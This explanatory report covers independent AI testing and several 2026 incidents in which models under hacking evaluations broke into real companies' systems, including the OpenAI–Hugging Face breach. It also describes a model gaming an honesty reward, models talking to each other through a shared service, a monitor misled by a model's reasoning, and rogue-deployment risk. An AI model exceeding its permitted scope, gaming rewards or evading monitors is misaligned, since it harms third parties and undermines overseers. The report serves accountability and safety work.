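# Who should test AI systems independently, and how testing bodies become competent

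## Who tests AI systems, and what independence and competence mean

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether people can trust an AI system to do what its provider claims. The idea comes from accounting. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), describes two problems that assurance has to solve: finding out whether a system deserves trust, and then conveying the evidence to buyers, users and regulators who lack the knowledge to check it themselves.

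Several kinds of organisation test AI systems. Companies that build the systems test them with their own staff. Outside evaluators, which include businesses and nonprofits, test systems built by others and interpret the results. Some governments have set up testing institutes, and some laws rely on the sort of laboratory or certification body that already checks electrical goods. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the companies that train the most capable models largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public learns.

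### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking products, classifies assessors by their relation to the product. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a software tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for nursing posts. If the vendor's own staff test the tool, that is first-party assessment. If the hospital tests it before buying, that is second-party assessment, because the hospital has a user's interest in the tool. A third party is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest in the tool.

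Under these definitions, a consultant who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control counts as first party, even if not an employee. A regulator that enforces consumer protection law can count as second party because it represents the users' interest.

Researchers who study AI audits often use the same words differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes a contractor who audits for the developer as a second party, and only an organisation with no contract with the developer as a third party. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that some people would call a paid consultant's audit "third party" but deny that it is external oversight. A laboratory that takes the vendor's fee can still be a third party under the ISO/IEC definition, as long as the vendor does not control it, but not under the stricter 2024 definition.

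### From a test to an accreditation

Testing means determining some characteristic of a thing by a set procedure. A laboratory might feed the CV tool 1,000 applications that experienced recruiters have already graded, and count how often the tool agrees with them. That yields a number, which is not yet a verdict. (In AI the word "evaluation" is at least as common. A UK cross-government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, keeps "testing" for checks on a whole system and "evaluation" for checks on the model inside it.)

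Inspection involves more judgement. An inspector would examine the tool as the hospital has installed it and decide whether it meets the requirements, which may be detailed, such as a rule about stored data, or general, such as a demand that recruiters can overrule the ranking. An audit gathers information and compares it with stated requirements. If the vendor has promised to check every new version for sex bias before release, the auditor reads the test logs and interviews the engineers to see whether the vendor did so, and may never run the tool.

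Any of these can support a formal statement that the tool meets its requirements. The statement is called a declaration when the vendor issues it and a certification when a third party does. Declarations generally suit cases where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it, according to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST. Accreditation applies to the laboratory or certifier rather than the CV tool. An authoritative body examines the organisation and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in specific tasks.

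A certificate is also only as good as the standard behind it. Carnahan and Phelps point out that a standard covering a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element cannot show that the pot is safe. Similarly, a certificate for the CV tool's data security would not show the hospital how well the tool ranks nurses.

### What independence consists of

ISO and IEC distinguish impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome, from independence, which is freedom from someone else's control or authority. Laboratories have to check their relationships for threats to impartiality. The standard for testing laboratories lists ownership, governance, management, personnel, shared resources, finances and contracts as possible sources of such threats, in a clause that Italy's accreditation body Accredia (2022) reproduces.

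Ownership is the simplest of these to check. If the vendor owns the testing firm, the firm answers to it. Individual testers may also own shares in the vendor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that everyone else on the audit disclose any they hold.

Payment is a harder problem, because somebody has to pay the tester. Much of the danger comes from the client's freedom to switch testers. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another that would give it. A related worry is that testers may sell other services to their clients. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain kinds of non-audit work to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar AI verifiers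 from selling advice on fixing the faults they find.

An evaluator with no financial interest in a developer can still have ties to it through staff. Evaluators and developers' employees often come from the same small professional and social circles and hold similar views about which AI risks matter, so an evaluator may overlook the same things as the developer.

Independence also depends on who controls the method. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between setting the rules of an evaluation (what counts as harm, how to score it) and supplying tasks or data within rules that others have set. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. The published record does not show Kenya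 running the models. Across twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed the tests without controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and the coding rests on public documents, but the mechanism is clear, since a provider that lends computing credits or model access can withdraw them.

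Whoever controls publication of test results decides whether anyone else can benefit from them. In *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) warned that non-disclosure agreements limit what red teams, outsiders who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can tell the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) requires at minimum that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties and any payment that depends on the result.

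### What competence consists of

An entirely independent tester may still be bad at testing. Competence depends first on staff, and AI testing needs more than programmers. Kalkar and colleagues list adversarial testing, data analysis, experiments and interviewing among the skills a team needs. They also suggest borrowing proficiency tests from forensic science, where supervisors can slip test samples into a laboratory's routine work so that analysts do not know which cases are real.

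Skilled testers can still use a bad method, so they also need evidence that the method is valid. For the CV tool, agreement with recruiters' past grades is a valid measure only if those grades predicted which applicants turned out to be good nurses. Such evidence is a standard requirement in other fields. Under the US nuclear regulator's guidance, for example, applicants compare the predictions of reactor accident models with experimental data.

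ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017) covers facilities and equipment as well as staff. In AI testing, the equipment is mostly computing power and access to the system. A chemistry laboratory can buy its own instruments, but an AI evaluator may need thousands of runs on a model that only the developer can supply. NTIA noted in 2024 that computing power was concentrated in the largest companies and some elite universities.

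Competence also requires knowledge of the sector. Someone who has never hired nurses may not notice that a hiring tool marks applicants down for a career break or a foreign qualification. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore approve verifiers only for defined categories of work, since a body fit to assess AI tutors in classrooms is not necessarily fit to assess hacking ability. Finally, a tester needs good security because it may hold applicants' personal data, or details of an unreleased model that a rival or a foreign government would want. A developer has good reason to refuse access to a tester that cannot protect this information.

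### Why a CV screener is harder to test than a kettle

A laboratory can test a kettle's safety by boiling it dry and checking that it switches itself off. The requirement is clear, kettles off the same line share a design, and the kettle will not change on the shop shelf. A machine-learning system, which derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, differs in all three respects.

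If the CV tool uses a language model, it may score the same application differently each time it runs, because such models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST statisticians compared two sets of puzzles on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. When given the same question repeatedly, the models were fairly consistent on word problems about simple tables, but less so on questions about whether an argument was logically valid. The averages alone would not have revealed this difference. Researchers at Princeton University reached a similar view from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models. They say accuracy is necessary but does not establish reliability, though they call their findings preliminary.

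Testers also lack a complete specification, because nobody can write down the correct ranking for every possible set of applications. CDEI pointed out that mathematical proof can guarantee some properties of software, but not that an AI system's outputs are fair. Testers therefore have to choose a stand-in for the correct ranking, such as the recruiters' past grades, which may reflect the recruiters' prejudices.

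An AI system's behaviour depends on its training data and on its prompt, the written instructions it receives. A tool trained on engineering firms' hiring records may assess nursing applicants poorly. If a hospital adds an instruction to prefer recent experience, the tool may rank applicants returning from parental leave lower, and a test of the vendor's default settings would have missed this.

The system also changes after the test, as when the vendor swaps in a newer model or the mix of applicants shifts. The UK framework tells government teams to retest whenever the data, the model or the processing steps change. Kalkar and colleagues would limit any finding to the version and use that the evaluator examined. A test before release also cannot replace observation afterwards. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, by NIST's Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), describes a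 growing need to monitor systems in real-world settings.

### How much a 90% pass rate on 100 cases tells us

Even a sound test of an unchanging system samples only some of the cases that the system will meet. Suppose the CV tool handles 90 of 100 test applications correctly. If the cases are independent draws from the applications the hospital will receive, the standard error, which measures how far such a score typically strays by luck, is

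√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 84% to 96%. A tool that really fails one application in seven could quite easily have produced this result.

The simple interval is also a little too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true pass rates. With 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The formula fails for a perfect score, because 100 passes out of 100 give a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, or a Bayesian equivalent. The Wilson interval runs from about 83% to 94% for 90 passes out of 100, and from about 96% to 100% for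 100 out of 100.

Adding test cases narrows the interval slowly. Halving its width takes four times as many cases, and estimating a 90% pass rate to within one percentage point either way takes about 3,500.

The test cases also have to be separate. A tester short of CVs might take ten real ones and make ten variants of each by changing names and dates. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of doing this with school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of scores between draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between variants of the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so the factor is 7.7, and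 100 such problems carry about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Variants of a CV may well be less alike than variants of an arithmetic template, but readers can't tell from a report that gives only "90% on 100 cases". Such omissions were normal until recently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found error bars "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests of language models.

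### The case for each kind of tester

In *Independent Evaluations* (March 2024), NTIA compared self-assessment with outside evaluation. Developers had better access to relevant material, and their internal methods were at the time more mature than outsiders' methods. Some industry bodies added that companies examine themselves more frankly when they do not have to publish the results. But a company assessing itself may be lenient, and the public has little reason to trust a favourable result. NTIA concluded that both kinds of evaluation were important and that self-assessment alone was unlikely to be enough. It also recognised that the strictest independence rules could leave too few qualified auditors, while looser rules would increase the supply but might weaken the audits.

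Buyers can also test AI systems. The hospital can try the tool on its own past applications, which no laboratory has, but it rarely knows how the vendor built the model. Specialist outside evaluators can combine skill with distance from the developer, but they usually need its permission to see anything unreleased. A government institute does not depend on clients' fees, but it is exposed to changes of government, tight budgets and public-sector pay. Accredited bodies have to prove their competence to someone other than the client, which is an advantage where agreed test methods exist. Such methods are scarce in AI. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

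Not every AI system needs an outside tester. Kalkar and colleagues note that one office might use a model to screen job applicants while another uses the same model to draft emails, and that perhaps only the screening warrants independent verification.

If the vendor advertises that independent experts have approved its CV tool, the hospital should therefore ask who chose the tester, who paid, and whether the vendor could have tried another tester after a bad result. It should also ask whether the tester saw the live system and its records or a demonstration, who could publish the findings, and whether they needed anyone's permission. Finally, it should ask how the tester showed that it had the skill for this particular job, and how it has updated its methods as the tool and the technology changed.

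## Developers testing their own models: the 2026 tests that reached real systems

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have in-house teams that test each model from partway through training until release. The early tests use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The teams test what the model can do, including things no customer should get from it, to determine which safeguards the company has to build. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began testing hacking skills in February 2025 with 40 exercises and has since added more, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). For such tests, developers normally turn off the filters that block hacking requests in the public product, because the filters would hide what the model can do.

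Early access lets staff correct a fault before it spreads. Much of a model's later training consists of scored tasks, and models sometimes learn to get the score without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that, in February 2026, began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. In-house testers can also ask the colleague who built a faulty task about it. In April, Anthropic froze its training tasks for about a month while their owners tested and repaired them, and flagged problems in more than 10%.

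In-house researchers also have the training records and computing power to investigate causes. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real tasks that a model could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model was willing to attack other organisations' systems to get a high score. An outside evaluator could not have run that experiment without Anthropic's tasks, training software and chips.

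### What in-house teams miss

An in-house team works to the company's schedule. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and some human reviewers dismissed warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms. This doesn't prove bad faith, but a reviewer who blocks a task delays colleagues.

Staff who build and test the same system also tend to overlook the same things. In April Anthropic made security a company-wide priority and moved about 150 product engineers onto security and related work. It later admitted that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those in outside contractors' environments.

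The company also decides what the public learns about a failed test, and when. One proposed remedy is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff.

Banks and large listed companies have long had internal audit departments. Internal auditors are company employees, but their head reports to the board of directors, usually through an audit committee, and not to the managers whose work they examine. While a testing team examines what the model can do, internal auditors check whether that team did what the company promised, such as whether someone checked the test machines before each run, or who received the alerts and what they did about them. The auditors don't need hacking skills themselves. If the head of research wants a finding dropped, they can take it to directors who do not work for that person. Their work is still first-party assessment,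 though, and a board that is eager for a launch can ignore them.

### Anthropic: four break-ins during a contractor's exercises

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four occasions on which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests. Each time, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States, built the exercises and their environments. Several leading developers trust Irregular with such work, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic supplied the prompts and used the exercises in its regular testing before release.

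The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had noticed the open connection. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model then entered a security company's systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and took credentials and customer-type records from a live database. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's systems but stopped once it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after failing to abort its task.

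Anthropic found these incidents only because OpenAI disclosed one of its own on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching its records. The search covered 141,006 runs and found three of the four incidents. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. The search missed a batch of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. Staff found the fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that was to review the case. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

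Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs, and a modest sample is very likely to miss failures this rare.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers had replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Stronger hints of a real target barely changed what Mythos 5 did until the evidence became unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured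 carrying on, and had been reckless. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Few outsiders could have done this analysis, which also drew on the model's internal activity, but the public had only the earlier, more favourable explanation for more than a month.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this severe. Nobody had thought to try an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted area. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the lower figure may be a poor guide to how they would behave on a real network.

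### The same contractor at Meta, OpenAI and Google

*Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reported on 6 August that a model from Meta, another client of Irregular, had reached the internet during a test by the firm and exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta blamed a misconfiguration, began its own investigation and promised to publish a report. OpenAI acknowledged a similar case, in which a model compromised a website that shared a name with the target in Irregular's exercise.

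Google's case took longer to become public. Its Gemini model entered three organisations' systems in May, during another Irregular test, but *The Wall Street Journal* did not break the story until 18 September. Google said that the model had stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company, and that Google had made sure the three organisations knew. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that all the affected developers had received notice in late July, so Google had probably known for about seven weeks before the story broke. The public account of the case relies on statements from Google and Irregular.

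Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the contractor's account. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for an exercise about a malicious employee, but their background check missed a little-known real website with the same name. Developers typically expected results from at least thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. The break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

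Irregular traces the issue to that single scenario, but Anthropic described a different scenario for each of the three incidents it disclosed in July, and only one included the name clash. All three involved an unintended internet connection, so a better name would not have been enough to prevent them all.

Irregular also waited for its clients' announcements before publishing its account, out of respect for their processes. In August, the firm declined to tell a reporter whether the problem had affected anyone besides the companies already named, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said that Google had already received its notice by then. A contractor in this position may know of a danger common to the whole industry and still let each client decide when to disclose it.

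### OpenAI and Hugging Face: a test run entirely in-house

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed an incident that involved no contractor. Its staff were running ExploitGym, a published set of hacking exercises, on the company's own infrastructure. The test machines were supposed to have no direct internet access and to fetch software through an internal service. Models found previously unknown flaws in that service, got online, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the exercises. In a forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported.

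Nobody had left a connection open by mistake here, as had happened with Irregular. But many of the test machines shared one set of login details for the software service, by design, and OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives the sequence:

- In late May an internal team saw a model using the service as a message board to reach other models, and saw forbidden internet access.
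- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 4 July the models' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July the models were back on the internet.

The managers who handled the crash did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. This failure had little to do with technical skill, since the tool worked and the responders correctly identified the source. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the June alarm in particular.

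Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. After a further alarm on 19 July, OpenAI staff realised on 20 July that their own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI investigated with help from CrowdStrike, a security company. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, separately examined the models' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August.

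The test was also partly to blame. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that models discussed on the message board during the incident. Many of the models already had the answer that OpenAI's scoring software required, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them no extra marks. They kept going because they had read in the published version of the test that the answer alone would not count.

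The delays between the break-ins and their discovery differed greatly:

| Test | Break-in | Developer learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September |
| Anthropic, three other models | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google, Gemini | May | Late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |

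OpenAI was the quickest, helped by its own alarms and by a victim that had noticed the attack.

### Containment as a testing skill

Testers who give a capable model tools and tell it to break into something now need to know how to run a secure laboratory. Earlier chatbot tests required little knowledge of network security because a bad answer was only text on a screen.

On 31 August Anthropic described practices it had asked of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. The first is that the test environment should by default connect to nothing except the model, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. Before the real runs start, testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, with no internet access. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task tends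 to look for a solution outside the exercise.

Prompts should state which systems the model may access. Anthropic recommends an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about the environment, which may be false, as it was in the Irregular exercises.

Irregular is less willing to cut off internet access entirely. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could help them do. Anthropic allows exceptions if the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted area. A correctly configured connection doesn't guarantee safety either. In a separate incident that the UK government's testers reported in August, they had deliberately allowed internet access.

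Live monitoring is difficult because nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack, and ordinary security software flags the legitimate work too. The monitor therefore has to be given the rules of the exercise. It also has to resist being misled by the model's reasoning. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. One that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

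An alert does little good unless someone is required to act on it. A stopping rule specifies in advance which events end a run, so engineers do not have to weigh an odd alert against a deadline. Anthropic now asks that a monitor alert a person and end the exercise whenever a run goes outside its scope. Under such a rule, OpenAI's ExploitGym run would have ended on 27 June, eleven days before the models got back online.

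These are sensible demands, but Anthropic wrote them, and they give it another hold over outside testers who already depend on it for access.

### METR's own security lapses

METR, which was called in to examine both Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents, also had security problems the same year. It holds access keys to unreleased models and confidential information about how companies build them. In February METR (2026) described its protections, which included security tests and audits at least once a year.

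In March an attacker stole a key to AI models from a server that a METR researcher had set up personally, and used the models for three weeks. METR (2026) estimated that this used about $600,000 in credits, which a developer had given it for free. The key worked only for publicly available models. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely use huge amounts of computing and produce odd errors, and because nobody was paying a bill that might have looked wrong.

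In May, after a tip-off that attackers were targeting it, METR shut down nearly all its public services. A few days later it restored one of them but missed a flaw that could have exposed unpublished test data, including some sensitive material that should not have been in the database. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers never got any of the data. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public and internal services, and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR found no evidence that models had hacked third parties.

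METR's independence from the developers did nothing to prevent either lapse. A yearly audit also does little to stop a researcher from putting a key on the wrong machine a week later.

### Reporting incidents when nobody is forcing the company

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. It specifies which cases OpenAI will report and what each report will contain. Alongside it, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. This process may matter more than the public disclosures,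 given what happened to the warning in May.

An obvious objection to the framework is that it relies on goodwill, since it is voluntary and OpenAI wrote the criteria, applies them and can change them. If there is no report on a model, outsiders cannot tell whether nothing happened or OpenAI decided that an incident did not meet the criteria. The summer's incidents provide evidence both for and against relying on goodwill. Anthropic published incidents that the known victims had not noticed, and later corrected its account in a way that made its models look worse, but Google's case became public through a newspaper.

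After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour. So far, these investigations have also needed the developer's consent. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information, but it lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if Anthropic agrees. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs.

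## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies and examine records and unfinished models that earlier testers had rarely seen. No law required this, and both companies kept some control over what the evaluators could publish.

### From finished models to risk reports

METR evaluated its first models for developers, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, in March 2023, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Much of its work since then has been testing models shortly before or after release. In September 2026, for example, it assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten working days to run a few tests of its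 own. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved it.

Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. This is partly because some models can tell a test from real use, and one that can also deceive might behave well only during the test (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo therefore wants third parties to assess the whole training run: the checkpoints, the tasks and rewards, the example answers the model learned from, and how staff responded to warning signs. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training because a model had learned to fake honesty. A tester who received only the released model could not have known about this.

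Testing at release may also come too late. Developers use new models internally first, and METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before it is released to the public.

Later that year METR reviewed a company's argument about risk instead of testing a model. Anthropic had argued in a report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique by Anthropic staff, sent written questions, interviewed employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report.

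METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought a model might act on bad aims without writing them down in its reasoning. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic had fixed its report in the meantime.

METR was more critical the next year. In May 2026, it found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

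METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR started from its own questions, whereas a reviewer of a company's risk report starts from the case the company has chosen to make. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and told METR how staff used and monitored it. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust.

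The companies had no right to approve that report, but any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out. METR also admitted that it had sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected those decisions.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. On 15 October the company announced the first team, six people from METR. They have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal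 AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company will not publish some safety information because it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

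Anthropic had also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. This promise is much looser than Amodei's, since a company could arguably keep it by hiring an auditor for two weeks.

Anthropic compares the METR team to resident bank examiners. US regulators station examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal records and question staff year-round. The comparison fits the daily routine, since someone on the premises learns which documents exist and can ask follow-up questions, but it does not fit the authority involved. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to stop an unsafe practice. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because METR has too few staff and too many ties to the company, but also because Anthropic can revoke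 whatever authority METR has.

METR has more freedom to publish than a bank examiner, whose reports are confidential. But a bank regulator can act on a finding that the public never sees, while METR can only publish and hope that a legislator, an investor or Anthropic acts on it. Redactions therefore limit METR's influence more than secrecy limits a bank regulator's.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed

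The most substantial result of METR's closer access so far comes from a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The study began two months before the October announcement. If models help build their successors, AI could advance too quickly for the people who are supposed to test and oversee it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the study ran from 12 August to 29 October, used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic also gave METR training metrics, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reported that METR neither requested nor received direct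 access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

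Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's main estimate is that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it only covers uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The ratio also depends on the earlier period as much as on the later one, so slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 would inflate it. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other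 companies' models.

An outsider could have calculated some of this from public releases, but would have seen a different pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump when Mythos arrived. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic never released, and the dates when most staff could start using them. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and a lasting change began to look more plausible than a single jump.

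METR was less sure about the cause. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. On the simplest reading, if AI had not helped, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon still has to wait for the training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

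### Two versions of the August report

METR had also read the private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it was far more reassuring than the private version, and outsiders could not have known this unless someone like METR had read both.

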